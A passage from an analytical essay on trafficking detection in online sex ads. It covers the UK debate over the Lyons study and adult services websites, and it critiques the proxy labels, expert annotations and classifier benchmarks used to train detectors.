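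The study's conclusion and later accounts of the findings are less cautious. The study concludes that the sites "actively enable sexual exploitation", a claim that the survivors' testimony supports much better than the scores do. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes the 59% as ads with "recognised trafficking indicators" and the risks as systemic, but omits the warning about evidence. An editorial in The Guardian (2026) said that just 8% of listings showed no warning signs.

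### What Lyons wants the sites to do

Lyons's first recommendation is a public consultation on whether to prohibit adult services websites. Many of the survivors wanted a ban. Others thought checks on the identity of advertisers and buyers, bookings through the site and closer monitoring could make the sites safer. Lyons also asks for a ban on access by under-18s, specialist refuges and independent advocates for survivors, and a council of survivors to advise the government. She wants the return of national police funding for modern slavery work, which was due to end in March 2026.

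Several recommendations would expand automated detection. Lyons wants Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, to make the sites search their own data for signs of trafficking and control. The data would include payments, bank details, internet addresses and patterns of contact. She also wants the law to require the sites to notify the authorities when they find such signs. Police would get more money to analyse advertising patterns.

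The effect of a duty to notify would depend on the threshold for reporting. If the threshold were a single indicator from the January analysis, the sites would have to report 92% of their ads. At three indicators they would report 37,307 ads, and at six, 5,028. By comparison, Thames Valley Police made 40 visits when it used STIM. Lyons does not set a threshold, and the sites' private data might well allow a better one than the public text does.

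Lyons disagrees with Ofcom about one indicator, advertising by a third party. Ofcom's guidance states that this can be a safety measure for some sex workers, for example those who speak little English, because the other person can write the ad and assess the clients. Lyons replies that a third party posting for a woman who doesn't speak English is a recognised marker of trafficking, and that a woman who did not write her own ad may not know which acts it offers. She wants the sites to prohibit third-party management unless they have verified it as legitimate and safe.

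Ofcom's description fits Irena, the newcomer whose flatmate Dana writes her ad in better English, and Lyons's fits the woman whose husband answered her messages. Neither Ofcom nor Lyons gives figures to show which of the two a site should expect to find behind a given profile. Ofcom also advises the sites to use STIM when they judge whether an ad is illegal. Lyons objects that STIM's designers made it for police officers who had no access to a site's internal records, and that the sites can do better.

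### How sex workers' organisations and the government responded

National Ugly Mugs, a British charity that circulates warnings about violent clients and supports more than 9,000 sex workers, responded on the day the study came out with *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety* (2026). The charity's chief executive accepted that the sites should maintain high standards to prevent abuses like those the survivors had described, but said the sites also let sex workers stay off the streets and check clients before meeting them. Closing the sites, the chief executive argued, would push people into "less visible and more dangerous situations".

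*Adult Services Websites (ASWs)* (2026), a parliamentary briefing from the same month by the charity National Ugly Mugs, disputes what several of the indicators mean but does not discuss Lyons's percentages. It quotes a National Crime Agency warning that red flags can produce false positives or cause police to miss genuine victims. It also quotes the agency as calling social media platforms "more significant" enablers of sexual exploitation than adult services websites, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's assessment, in earlier research, that these websites are almost certainly the most significant enabler.

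Some anti-exploitation charities side with the sex workers in opposing prohibition. Changing Lives' *Unintended Consequences* opposes a ban because the charity's outreach service, Netreach, uses the visible ads to offer people support, and because organised criminals would carry on out of sight. Lyons's own survey of foreign laws partly supports this position, as she records that the US law FOSTA-SESTA led to few prosecutions and pushed activity into less visible parts of the internet. There is more agreement about moderation than about a ban. According to Unseen's *Adult Services Websites Summary* (2023), police, charities and five of the sites wanted identity checks, compulsory data sharing and proactive moderation, as long as the moderation was well informed and protected consensual sex work.

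The government had accepted much of the diagnosis before Lyons published. In a written answer from October 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2024), the Home Office minister Jess Phillips called adult services websites the most significant enabler of trafficking. In a debate the following September, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2025), a minister described seeing women found on the sites "being supported and taken to safety", and seeing too few perpetrators convicted.

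Action on the recommendations has come mainly from other politicians. Members of Parliament or peers drew on them to table amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. In June 2026 Lyons was still pressing ministers and regulators to carry out the reforms. In October a cross-party group in the Northern Ireland Assembly called for a ban on all websites that advertise prostitution, according to Evangelicals Now's *Time to ban pimping websites says inquiry* (2026).

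### The same customers read every ad

Giommoni worked on trafficking indicators before coming to doubt them. In *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market*, Giommoni and Ikwu (2024) wrote software that collected 17,362 British ads for female sex workers and searched them for indicators, much as Lyons's team later did on a larger scale. In a December 2024 paper, Giommoni took the opposite position and argued that nobody can identify trafficking from the ads.

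The central argument is that exploiters and independent sex workers write ads for the same customers, so competition tends to make their ads alike, whether or not the person advertised is being coerced. If customers want a cheerful young woman with a free evening, both have a reason to promise one, and both will adopt any phrase or style of photograph that brings in more calls. An exploiter also has a reason to hide coercion, since it might put off some customers and attract the police.

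Lyons also writes that the sites make it easy to conceal exploitation behind a professional presentation and apparent independence, and she concludes that someone should analyse the ads more thoroughly. Giommoni would conclude the opposite, because if the concealment works, many victims' ads will have no unusual features to analyse.

A little probability makes the disagreement exact. The odds that an ad with a certain feature involves trafficking are

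odds before seeing the feature × (share of trafficking ads with the feature ÷ share of other ads with the feature)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 4% of ads involve trafficking, so the odds are 4 to 96. If "new in town" appears in 60% of trafficking ads and 60% of the others, the ratio is 1, and an ad with the phrase still has a 4% chance of involving trafficking. If it appears in 60% of trafficking ads but only 20% of the others, the ratio is 3, the odds become 12 to 96, and the chance rises to about 11%. People can therefore agree that "new in town" often appears in victims' ads but disagree about whether the phrase is useful, because its usefulness depends just as much on how often it appears in other ads.

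National Ugly Mugs gives reasons to think that people who have not been trafficked often show these features too. Some classified sites treat each part of a city as a separate market, so a woman who wants clients from across Manchester has to post several ads with the same phone number. Some sell ads for seven days at a time, so anyone who collects ads for a month will see the same person repeatedly. Sex workers go on tour and book hotels in advance in Glasgow and Southampton. They may keep one profile as a dominatrix and another in a gentler style, with different pictures. Some who are disabled or uneasy with computers ask a friend to post the ad and take the calls, and many whose first language is not English copy the text of someone else's ad. The charity knows the trade well, but it gives no figures for how common each practice is, so its list does not establish that these innocent explanations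 usually apply.

Ofcom also tells the sites that they will probably find it difficult to distinguish ads for people under someone else's control from ads for independent workers. Some police have doubts as well. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* reports that some American forces have stopped running sting operations based on escort ads, partly because they found few victims for the number of ads searched.

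Giommoni allows one exception, for victims already known to investigators, such as a missing girl whose face turns up in an ad. This is consistent with the rest of the argument because the evidence that she is a victim comes from outside the ad, which only shows where she is and how to reach her.

Giommoni also concedes that flags may help police set priorities, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Using flags for triage, to decide which cases a person examines first, works only if flagged ads are more likely than the rest to involve trafficking. With a likelihood ratio of 1, police would do just as well choosing ads at random. Accepting triage therefore means accepting that the ads contain some information, and even weak information can be useful. With the invented figures above, a force that could make 40 visits would expect to find one or two victims if it chose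 ads at random, and four or five if it chose ads with the phrase. In the second case, it would also visit about 35 people who were not victims. Whether that is justified depends on how a visit affects those 35 people, which these figures don't measure.

Giommoni holds that there is no evidence that the indicators work. Critics have a good reply: Lugo-Graulich compared trafficking ads with ads known to be for other sex work and found that some kinds of language did predict trafficking. This research only partly supports the checklists, however. The National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), which summarises it, reports that many widely used indicators are probably unreliable.

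The other reply is that competition for customers makes ads alike in the things customers notice, such as the text, photographs and price. Customers do not see that one bank card paid for nine profiles, or that someone updated all nine from the same internet address at four in the morning. An exploiter has less reason to disguise these things, at least until the sites start to look for them. This is why Lyons emphasises the sites' internal records. They would still need checking against real cases, because Dana may pay for Irena's ad with her own card and post it from the flat they share, which would show up as two names on one card and one internet address.

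### Harm from accurate detection

If a detector flagged every trafficking victim and nobody else, most of Giommoni's objections would no longer apply, but many sex workers' organisations would still have reasons to oppose it.

They are concerned with what happens after a flag, even a correct one. A trafficked migrant may have no right to stay in the country, and the officers who free her may also report her. The *Sexual exploitation and sex work joint fact sheet* (2024) argues that police raids expose everyone on the premises, including survivors of exploitation, to prosecution, immigration detention and deportation, and that most raids on suspected brothels in the name of fighting modern slavery lead to no survivor being referred for support. Someone with reason to expect this will hide from the police, as the woman who ran out of the back door did. A better detector would send officers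 to her more often, but it would not make her more willing to talk to them.

Scanning can also cause harm even if the detector is perfectly accurate. To find the few ads that involve trafficking, the software has to collect and store all of them, along with the faces, phone numbers and movements of people who have done nothing wrong and who may be hiding their work from their families, landlords or other employers. National Ugly Mugs reports that sex workers already worry about what the sites do with their identity documents and whether the sites share them with the police without good reason. If workers respond by leaving the sites, they lose a way to check clients in advance.

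Human Rights Watch's *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* responds to the US State Department's 2024 trafficking report, which encouraged technology companies to detect suspicious patterns with algorithms and report them to the police. Human Rights Watch calls it dangerous to collect data on marginalised groups and automate decisions about what counts as trafficking, because women of colour, migrants and queer people already face profiling under systems that do not distinguish consensual sex work from trafficking. It expects language models to repeat old stereotypes, and cites as an example a Department of Homeland Security campaign that asked hotel staff to look out for guests who request extra towels, wait at the bar for someone to pick them up, or collect cash left on tables. To stay safe, sex workers meet clients in public first and avoid traceable payments.

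Much of this argument is about accuracy. A model that mistakes safety precautions for signs of trafficking has a high false-positive rate, and a better model might not make that mistake. The hotel campaign relied on people with a list of tips, so it shows what a model might learn from bad indicators but does not test any model. Only the objection to mass surveillance of groups whom the police already treat badly would still apply to a perfect detector.

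Human Rights Watch cites a 2024 report which found that platforms have an incentive to report too much suspected child sexual abuse material, and that the volume overwhelms the police. This bears directly on Lyons's proposals, because the incentive would be at least as strong under a duty to notify the authorities about possible trafficking. A site that could be punished for failing to report a victim, but faces no penalty for reporting an independent sex worker, will report when in doubt. Doubt would be very common, because a reviewer can often see that an abuse image is illegal but can rarely tell from a sex ad whether someone is being trafficked.

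The people whom the software is supposed to protect, or might flag, have seldom had a say in its design. For *Policing sex work online*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, Brown (2024) interviewed 21 people, including sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' rights organisations, about AI models that sort online sex ads for the police. They feared that the models would continue a long history of anti-trafficking measures that do harm, especially to racialised, migrant and transgender sex workers. Brown concludes that developers should be cautious about building such models without sex workers' input and a sound knowledge of the industry.

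Brown connects these fears to the history of policing sex work. When sex work moved online, workers escaped some of the police attention that street workers had always had. Software that reads every ad brings that attention back on a scale street patrols never reached. In 2013 Google gave $3 million to three anti-trafficking organisations to develop such tools, and since then more than 50 charities, universities and companies have said they are building similar ones. Brown argues that policymakers treat computer scientists as objective authorities on a trade they may know little about, and disregard sex workers who describe it from experience.

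Brown interviewed a small number of people, chosen for their knowledge of sex work, about the likely effects of proposed systems. Their answers are informed predictions and cannot establish how often the harm occurs. The interviews are most useful for identifying problems an engineer might never think of, and a developer could have learned a good deal from them with little effort.

Survivors of trafficking disagree about automated detection and the sites it monitors. Human Rights Watch quotes survivors who warn that trafficking data is "limited and notoriously inaccurate" and that a system trained on bad data will learn badly. Many of the women Lyons interviewed wanted the sites closed, and others wanted stronger monitoring of every ad. One had felt silenced in sex workers' advocacy groups that disputed her view of her own experience as exploitation. Who recruits the interviewees can affect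 which views are heard. Support organisations for survivors recruited Lyons's interviewees, while National Ugly Mugs hears mostly from people who are still selling sex and want to continue safely. People in each group can describe their own experience with authority but can't say how many people are in the other group.

Supporters of detection can fairly answer that doing nothing also causes harm. The women in Lyons's study described severe violence, and one survived a man's attempt to kill her. Supporters can add that much of the harm from detection comes from particular responses to a flag, which governments and police forces could change. One survivor reported her exploiter to officers who immediately treated the case as trafficking; a court convicted him, and he lost his assets. Another now works with charities that have accompanied the police on operations so that the women the police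 meet have someone to talk to. Most of the objections to flags would no longer apply if the worst that could follow one were a text message with the number of a support service.

Sex workers' organisations object less to automated detection than one might expect. National Ugly Mugs argues for keeping the sites open partly because visible ads help support services and police identify exploitation, which requires someone to look at the ads. It notes without complaint that some larger sites already screen ads for signs of risk and pass the worst cases to the police. It asks for clear rules, a right of appeal when a site removes an ad, partnerships with specialist services, and ways to report a worrying ad that do not automatically lead to enforcement. The difficulty is trust, because a sex worker who receives a friendly text message can't tell who else has her number, and a court may order a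 charity to hand over a list it promised to keep private.

### The four questions in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answer to each affects how much weight the next one can bear.

1. **What do the labels record?** Classifiers and checklists both depend on somebody's judgement of what looks suspicious. Supporters treat this as professional knowledge. Human Rights Watch suspects that much of it is stereotype, in which case a system could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be wrong about trafficking.

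2. **Do trafficking ads differ from other sex ads?** Giommoni says that competition for the same customers makes them alike, while Lyons believes that numbers of shared contacts, repeated text and the sites' private records reveal control by a third party. To settle it, researchers need ads from confirmed trafficking cases and ads from people who are known not to be victims, so that they can compare how often each feature occurs in both.

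3. **How often is a flag right?** Even a real difference between the ads may be too small to be useful when most of the people on a site are not victims. Supporters cite the victims they have found, and critics ask how many other people the police visited to find them, and how many of those victims would have come to light anyway.

4. **What happens to the people flagged?** An offer of help that the recipient can ignore may justify a detector that is usually wrong. If a flag brings a raid, a closed account or a deportation, even a correct one can leave a victim worse off.

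## What the labels record

To train or test a detector, researchers need ads that someone has already labeled as trafficking or not. They almost never know which ads actually involve trafficking, so they use proxy labels: an expert's opinion of the ad, a rule applied to its contents, a phone number that also appears on another site, or a connection to a police case. A model trained on these labels learns to predict them, and whether it also learns to predict trafficking depends on how closely the labels match the crime. More training on the same labels cannot show how close that match is.

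Rodriguez Perez (2023), in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, reviewed 40 studies of online escort ads and gives three reasons why good labels are scarce. Trafficking cases are a small minority of the ads, police restrict access to their files, and labelling a suspicious ad without concrete evidence is subjective.

### Expert suspicion

Tong and colleagues published Trafficking-10k, a set of labelled ads, with their network in 2017. It is the only labelled set that Rodriguez Perez found in use across several studies. Tong's team drew the ads at random from a large store of American and Canadian escort ads, and three annotators from Marinus Analytics, the company behind Traffic Jam, labelled them. Two of the annotators had worked on trafficking for more than five years and the third for more than one.

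Annotators saw one ad per page and had to answer a question before moving on: "In your opinion, would you consider this advertisement suspicious of human trafficking?" The seven answers ran from "certainly no" to "certainly yes", with "unsure" in the middle. The interface disabled one option, presumably "unsure", for ten seconds to encourage an intuitive decision. The label therefore records an experienced person's intuition about how an ad looks. The annotators saw only the ad, so they could not check whether they were right.

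To see how consistent these intuitions were, Tong and colleagues gave all three annotators the same 1,000 ads. On average, two annotators agreed 83% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who each call a third of the ads suspicious at random will still agree on more than half of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

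*D*<sub>o</sub> is the share of pairs of labels that disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would disagree if someone paired the labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is 17%. About 32% of the ads in the full set count as suspicious, so random pairs would disagree 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 44% of the time. That gives an alpha of about 0.61, close to the 0.62 in the paper. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

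Two police officers also labelled some of the ads, one 500 and the other 100. They agreed with the expert annotators 62% of the time, with an alpha of 0.42. The annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time, with an alpha of 0.62. Tong and colleagues call the gap reasonable, because the officers knew only local ads while the annotators had seen cases from across the United States.

The officers' agreement rate and alpha do not fit a yes-or-no count. With only two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 50%, so 62% agreement could produce an alpha of at most 0.24. The reported alpha is higher, which suggests that the researchers compared the officers' answers on a finer scale, where exact agreement is harder. If so, the fall from 83% to 62% overstates how far the police and the annotators differed on the basic question.

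For training, Tong and colleagues reduced the seven answers to two, which gave 3,257 suspected ads and 6,992 others. This removed much of the doubt recorded in the original answers. *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* (Wang, Laber and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the seven answers for a somewhat larger version of the set, which has 12,350 ads and slightly different names for the answers.

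| Label | Number of ads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly unlikely | 1,977 | 16.0% |
| Unlikely | 1,904 | 15.4% |
| Slightly unlikely | 3,619 | 29.3% |
| Unsure | 796 | 6.4% |
| Weakly likely | 3,515 | 28.5% |
| Likely | 457 | 3.7% |
| Strongly likely | 82 | 0.7% |

Of the 4,054 ads on the "likely" side, 87% are only "weakly likely", and 82 ads, or 2%, are "strongly likely". The typical positive example is an ad that an expert found slightly more suspicious than not. Studies also differ in how they treat "unsure", the middle step of the scale. Wang and colleagues counted "unsure" ads as unlikely when they compared their results with the earlier network, but most researchers leave them out, according to Rodriguez Perez.

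Wang and colleagues argue that collapsing the scale discards information, so their network predicts the step on the scale instead. Its predictions differed from the expert's answer by an average of 0.77 of a step. Predicting the step is an improvement because it keeps the annotators' doubt in the data, but the steps still measure suspicion.

The published scores are also based on annotators' suspicions. The network that Tong and colleagues built had a precision of 71.4%, meaning that 71.4% of the ads it flagged had looked suspicious to an annotator. Nobody knows how many of them advertised a victim. The researchers also measured human performance on the task, at a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 70.9%, and treated this as the upper limit for any model. On F1, which combines precision and recall, the human scored 0.737 and the 2017 network 0.665. The best later scores that Rodriguez Perez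 collected, 0.696 from 2019 and 0.69 from 2023, are still below the human score. Language models improved greatly in those years, so inconsistent labels are a likely reason for the lack of progress, although some of the later models also didn't have the photos.

Agreement between experts would mean more if they had formed their opinions independently. Tong and colleagues tested simple classifiers that used only 108 keywords supplied by police officers. The best of these scored 69.9% on a measure that gives suspicious and other ads equal weight, against 62.5% for the best classifier that used 108 automatically chosen words. The officers' keywords therefore predicted fairly well which ads the annotators would find suspicious. The officers and annotators may both have learned from real cases what trafficking looks like. They may also have learned the same list of warning signs, in which case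 their agreement is little evidence that the signs are correct.

A feature can also become suspect without any new evidence, because it is used like one that is already suspect. The list of warning signs that Wang and colleagues obtained from Global Emancipation Network, an anti-trafficking charity, includes the cherry and lollipop emojis as signs of an underage victim. Their software looked for emojis that advertisers use in similar contexts and found grapes, strawberries, sweets and ice cream. They suggest that all of these should perhaps be flags for underage victims too. But the software would also group cherries with strawberries if adults used them interchangeably as innuendo. It only finds emojis with similar uses, so the link to underage victims comes entirely from the original list.

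### When the experts disagree

The Trafficking-10k annotators were colleagues, whereas Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016) chose two experts with very different experience for *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*. One was a police officer who specialised in trafficking and the other was a trafficking survivor. Both read the same 150 Backpage ads, selected from those with at least one supposed indicator of trafficking, such as third-person language, a low body weight or a mention of certain Asian countries.

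The officer marked 38 ads as trafficking and the survivor marked 139. They agreed that 31 ads were trafficking and 4 were not, which is 23% of the total and gives an alpha of about −0.58. The survivor may have recognised things that the officer missed, or may have read a terrible experience into ordinary ads. The officer may have been thinking of what a prosecutor could prove. The ads alone are not enough to determine who was closer to the truth.

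Alvari and colleagues treated an ad as negative if either expert had said it was not trafficking. As a result, 108 ads that only the survivor considered trafficking, and 7 that only the officer did, became examples of harmless advertising. A model trained on these labels flagged 145 new ads, and the experts confirmed 134, a precision of 92%. This figure again measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels. If the survivor's yes was enough to confirm an ad, ads picked at random from the same group would have been confirmed at about the same rate, because the survivor had said yes to 93% of the first sample.

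In a follow-up using the same raw data, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Detecting Human Trafficking*, Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2017) used a single police expert "to reduce the inconsistency". The officer marked 70 of 200 ads as "of interest" to law enforcement. That is a more accurate name for the label, since an officer can judge what interests the police. But the researchers then describe the other 130 ads as not related to trafficking, which doesn't follow. Dropping the second expert made the data consistent by removing the evidence that the question was hard.

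### Labels written by rules

Expert labelling is slow, so some researchers turn the experts' ideas into rules for a program to apply. In *T-NET*, Nair, Liu and colleagues note that investigators need months or years to obtain one definitive label. They wrote rules, with keywords similar to those in the STIM checklist, to sort groups of near-duplicate ads into trafficking, independent sex work and spam. One rule marks a group as trafficking if it advertises four or more people. The researchers chose this threshold by plotting the number of names per group and looking for a sharp bend in the curve. The bend shows where large groups become unusual, which has no particular connection with coercion.

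Nair and colleagues checked the rules on 10,199 real ads that collaborators in the field had labelled by hand. On average, a rule applied to 10.7% of the ads and was right 53% of the time. They designed their model to tolerate this noise, for instance by giving less weight to groups on which the rules conflict, so it can do better than any one rule. But it can't correct an error that the rules and the hand labels share, and the hand labels are themselves expert judgements.

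Because real ads contain personal details, the team also released an artificial collection, with text generated by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. To create the trafficking cases, they inserted keywords from their own rules and had each group advertise at least three people. Independent workers appeared alone or in pairs, with one or two phone numbers. Dana and Irena, the two flatmates who share a phone, would count as independent workers here, but a third flatmate could make them a trafficking case. The collection is useful for checking that software runs properly and for comparing methods, but a high score on it shows that a model has recovered the rules the team used to create the data.

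### A phone number on two sites

A shared phone number looks like firmer evidence because a program can find one without anyone having to judge the ad, but its meaning depends on where else the number appears. Nagpal and colleagues used shared numbers to label ads as coming from a common source, which is a modest claim. *The Trafficker's Pitch* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) made a larger claim by using them to label job ads as at risk of trafficking.

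Zhou and colleagues wanted to catch deceptive recruiters before they found a victim. They began with 96 job ads on Craigslist and traced them to ten job boards in Chinese and Russian for work in the United States, and to one escort site. They copied every ad on these sites, extracted the phone numbers, and searched Google for each number to see where else it appeared. Two rounds of searching brought in 1.7 million more posts. They then sorted the websites into types, partly by looking for words such as "escort" in the site names. They labeled a job ad "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort site, and "safe" otherwise.

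This produced 1,605 risky ads. The researchers added other pages that Google had found for the same phone numbers, which brought the total to 2,816 out of 85,841 unique ads, or 3.3%.

A phone number that appears on both a job board and an escort site is good evidence that the employer is connected to commercial sex. A massage parlour that also sells sexual services may well advertise for staff on one site and for customers on the other. Its workers may know what the job is, or they may arrive to find that someone has lied to them and taken their passports. The job ad gets the same label in both cases. If Dana advertised for a cleaner and gave the number she shares with Irena, that ad would be labelled risky too.

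Zhou and colleagues encounter this problem themselves. They exclude openly advertised sex work from their analysis of industries because, although many of these ads have the risky label, they usually describe the job accurately. The label is supposed to capture deceptive recruitment, which does not include accurate ads for sex work.

The opposite error, labelling a trafficking ad as safe, may be just as common. Someone who recruits workers for a farm or a restaurant and then holds them there by force has no reason to put the job ad's phone number on an escort site, so ads for that kind of trafficking would all count as safe. So would any ad without a phone number. In UNODC's 2026 report, forced labour accounts for nearly as many detected victims as sexual exploitation.

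To test the label, Zhou and colleagues had people check 420 of the ads for signs that earlier research associates with trafficking recruitment, such as vague duties, promises of high pay and requests to make contact away from the site. They found at least one sign in 239 of the 250 risky ads (95.6%) and in 9 of the 170 safe ones (5.3%), so the two groups read very differently.

It is much weaker as evidence about trafficking, because it checks one proxy against another. The readers did not speak to any worker or employer, and nobody compared the ads with known cases. The two proxies also overlap. Every risky ad has a phone number by definition, while many of the safe ones have none, so an ad might have passed the test just because it asked applicants to call. An underground brothel with willing staff would also be vague about duties, offer good money and prefer applicants to call.

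Most of the individual classifiers had precision and recall of around 90%. A classifier that combined them by majority vote had a precision of 99% and a recall of 94% on risky ads according to the paper's text, or 96% and 99% according to its main table of results. These scores show only that the combined classifier can usually guess from an ad's wording whether its phone number appears on an escort site, though Zhou and colleagues conclude that nearly all the ads it flags are "true trafficking-related content". The samples used to test the individual classifiers contained 20% or 50% risky ads, a far higher share than in the full collection, which makes their precision look better.

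Even that skill may come partly from recognising the sites where the ads appeared. Ten of the twenty sites that supplied job ads contributed only risky ones, probably because the researchers reached them by searching for numbers they had already marked as risky. These ten sites supplied 44% of the risky ads before duplicates were removed. A model could do well on them by recognising a site's layout or habitual phrases, without learning anything about recruiters. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the model on sites it had not seen in training.

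Zhou and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on the ads, and the results were much poorer. Without examples, DeepSeek v3.2 was right 81% of the time, Gemini 63%, and two small Qwen models 27% and 12%. They then added examples and a rule to mark an ad as risky if it showed at least two warning signs, such as unclear pay or no named employer. DeepSeek's accuracy fell slightly to 79%, and Gemini's stayed at 63%. The larger Qwen model's accuracy rose to 42% and the smaller one's to 81%. On a sample with 80% safe ads, a program that labeled every ad safe would score 80%.

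The paper attributes the weak results to the models' limited sensitivity to subtle signs of trafficking. Another explanation is that the language models were judging the text of the ad, while the correct answer depended on a different website that they could not see. A model that recognised an honest job offer from a brothel and called it safe would have been marked wrong. Trained classifiers, by contrast, could learn what the label tracked from thousands of examples. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well language models, including the stronger ones released since, could recognise trafficking.

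Zhou and colleagues used the combined model to compare industries. It marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage ads as risky, or 60%. These must be mostly the model's own predictions, since only 2,816 unique ads had the risky label to begin with. Zhou and colleagues call massage the "most heavily trafficked industry" in the data. They also report a risky share of 44.6% among ads that ask for women, compared with 3.5% among ads with no stated preference. One would expect both results from a model that detects links to commercial sex, whether or not trafficking is common in massage parlours.

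Zhou and colleagues warn that innocent businesses may reuse phone numbers, that mistakes could affect stigmatised trades such as massage, and that a person should review every flag before anyone acts on it. They describe the output as a sign of potential risk, not a confirmed case. However, they call the labels "ground truth" in their abstract, and a police force or job board that reads only the abstract could easily assume that traffickers posted all 9,558 ads.

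### Police cases

Phone numbers can also connect ads to people the police have investigated. *Always lurking*, a 2017 paper, describes how researchers did this in Memex, a three-year programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Police partners around the country gave them details of past and current cases, and the researchers used ads with phone numbers from those cases as positive examples. A link to a case is better evidence than an opinion about wording, because an investigator had some reason outside the ad to take an interest. But the cases included suspected as well as proven trafficking, and a number can also match ads for other people who used the same phone.

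The negative examples were harder to find, since police do not keep files on people they have no reason to investigate. Memex paid experts to label some ads as harmless, but there were too few of these ads. The researchers therefore picked groups of ads at random and labelled them negative, assuming that trafficking is rare enough for this to be nearly always right. Some of these random ads must have advertised victims, and the training would have taught the model to classify those ads as harmless.

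A more serious problem came from collecting the two groups in different ways. The positive ads came from wherever the police partners worked, and the random ones came from everywhere. If a partner worked in Phoenix, a classifier could score well by treating the word "Phoenix" as a sign of trafficking. The mix of websites also differed. Among about 601,000 labelled ads, 52% of the positive ones came from Backpage, compared with 45% of the negative ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a set of that size. The groups also varied in their number of ads, and advertisers had copied text from one another, so a passage that a model memorised in training could reappear in the test.

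*Always lurking* proposes several remedies. Researchers can delete place names from the text, or choose random ads whose locations, websites and group sizes match those of the positive ads. They can also keep copies of the same ad from appearing in both the training and the test data. These steps help only with differences that someone has thought to look for. For example, deleting "Phoenix" leaves the names of its suburbs and hotels, and its local slang. The paper notes that researchers cannot be sure complex neural networks have not picked up such biases, so the team preferred simpler models whose most important words a person could inspect.

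The team eventually switched from scoring ads for risk to detecting specific clues, because police officers told them that clues were more useful than a single score. A clue might be that an ad mentions several women, offers risky services or belongs to a series that moves between cities. The researchers began to build these clues into DIG, a search system with more than 100 million ads that over 200 police agencies were using. An officer can check a clue by reading the ads, and then decide whether, for instance, travel between cities suggests trafficking. A risk score would include that judgment without showing it. The clues are still only features that experts believe to be relevant, so a tool that detects them accurately will still mislead an officer who trusts a bad one.

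By then DIG and the other Memex tools had contributed to at least three prosecutions and the rescue of more than 25 victims. These results are good evidence that a searchable archive helps investigators build cases, but they do not test the risk score, which, according to the paper, nobody can validate without a real investigation.

### What investigators look for, and what courts can prove

Even perfect case files would cover only the trafficking that police had found, which can distort a model trained on them. Suppose that a city has 1,000 massage ads and 1,000 ads from escorts who work in hotels, and that 40 ads in each group involve trafficking. The police have a squad for massage parlours, so they investigate half of the massage ads and a tenth of the hotel ads, chosen at random. They will confirm about 20 cases in the first group and 4 in the second. A researcher who labels the confirmed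 cases as positive and everything else as negative will find trafficking five times as common among massage ads, although the true rates are equal.

A classifier trained on these labels will give massage ads higher scores. If the police use these scores to decide where to investigate, they will investigate more parlours, confirm more cases there, and produce even more lopsided training data for the next version. The error is in treating uninvestigated ads as innocent, even though every confirmed case is real. Lugo-Graulich's study of US case files avoids this error by comparing trafficking ads with ads from cases that investigators judged to be something else, but it still depends on which cases the police opened.

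Restricting the labels to convictions would make the positive examples more trustworthy but worsen the selection bias. Few cases get that far, as Britain's low charging rate shows. A victim may be too frightened to testify, may have left the country, or may still love the person who sold her. Prosecutors may prefer a charge that is easier to prove, such as controlling prostitution or money laundering. The trafficking in such cases was still real, but a researcher who relies on verdicts must leave the ad out or, worse, count it as harmless.

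Convictions also probably overrepresent cases that involve minors, which are easier to prove because US prosecutors need not show force when the victim is under 18. A model trained on convictions would therefore learn to treat signs of youth as evidence of trafficking. It might then miss a 35-year-old woman whose husband controls her, and flag adults who claim to be 19 to attract customers.

### What adequate ground truth would need

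A better set of labels would start with ads chosen at random, not ads selected by the police or a detector. Investigators would apply a fixed legal definition, rely on evidence from outside the ad, and work without seeing the detector's score. They would try as hard to show that someone is not a victim as to show that she is, and would have a third category for cases they cannot resolve. Each label would also need a date, since a person's situation can change.

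If 4% of ads involved trafficking, researchers would have to investigate about 2,500 to find 100 that did. Nair and colleagues estimate that one definitive answer would take months or years.

Money would not remove the ethical difficulties. The investigator has to contact the person in the ad, but the trafficker may answer the phone, or may punish a victim caught talking to a stranger. The investigator may also reach the wrong conclusion from a single conversation, as did the officers who visited one survivor's workplace. Someone under another person's control is hardly free to agree or refuse to take part in research. The most tightly controlled victims would be the hardest to reach, so the results would leave them out.

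Researchers would also have to promise confidentiality that they might be unable to keep. People will talk about illegal work or an expired visa only if they trust the listener to keep it private, but a researcher who discovers a 15-year-old, or a woman in immediate danger, has to do more than record a label. The finished data would also link faces and phone numbers to verified accounts of who sells sex and why, which a blackmailer, an abusive former partner or an immigration officer would want.

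Volunteers could supply a smaller and safer collection. Survivors could contribute old ads and say during which months someone controlled them, and sex workers could contribute ads they posted freely. The evidence would come from the contributors themselves rather than from the ad, and they could withdraw it later. These volunteers would not be typical, because survivors in touch with a charity have already escaped, and sex workers who trust researchers are probably more secure than a newcomer like Irena. The collection therefore could not show how common trafficking is on any site, but it could show whether a detector gives higher scores to ads posted under coercion than to ads posted freely, which none of the labels above can do with confidence.

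## Whether trafficking ads differ from other sex ads

Only one large study has compared ads from trafficking cases with ads from cases judged not to be trafficking. Lugo-Graulich led it for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, and published it in 2022.

### How the study made its comparison

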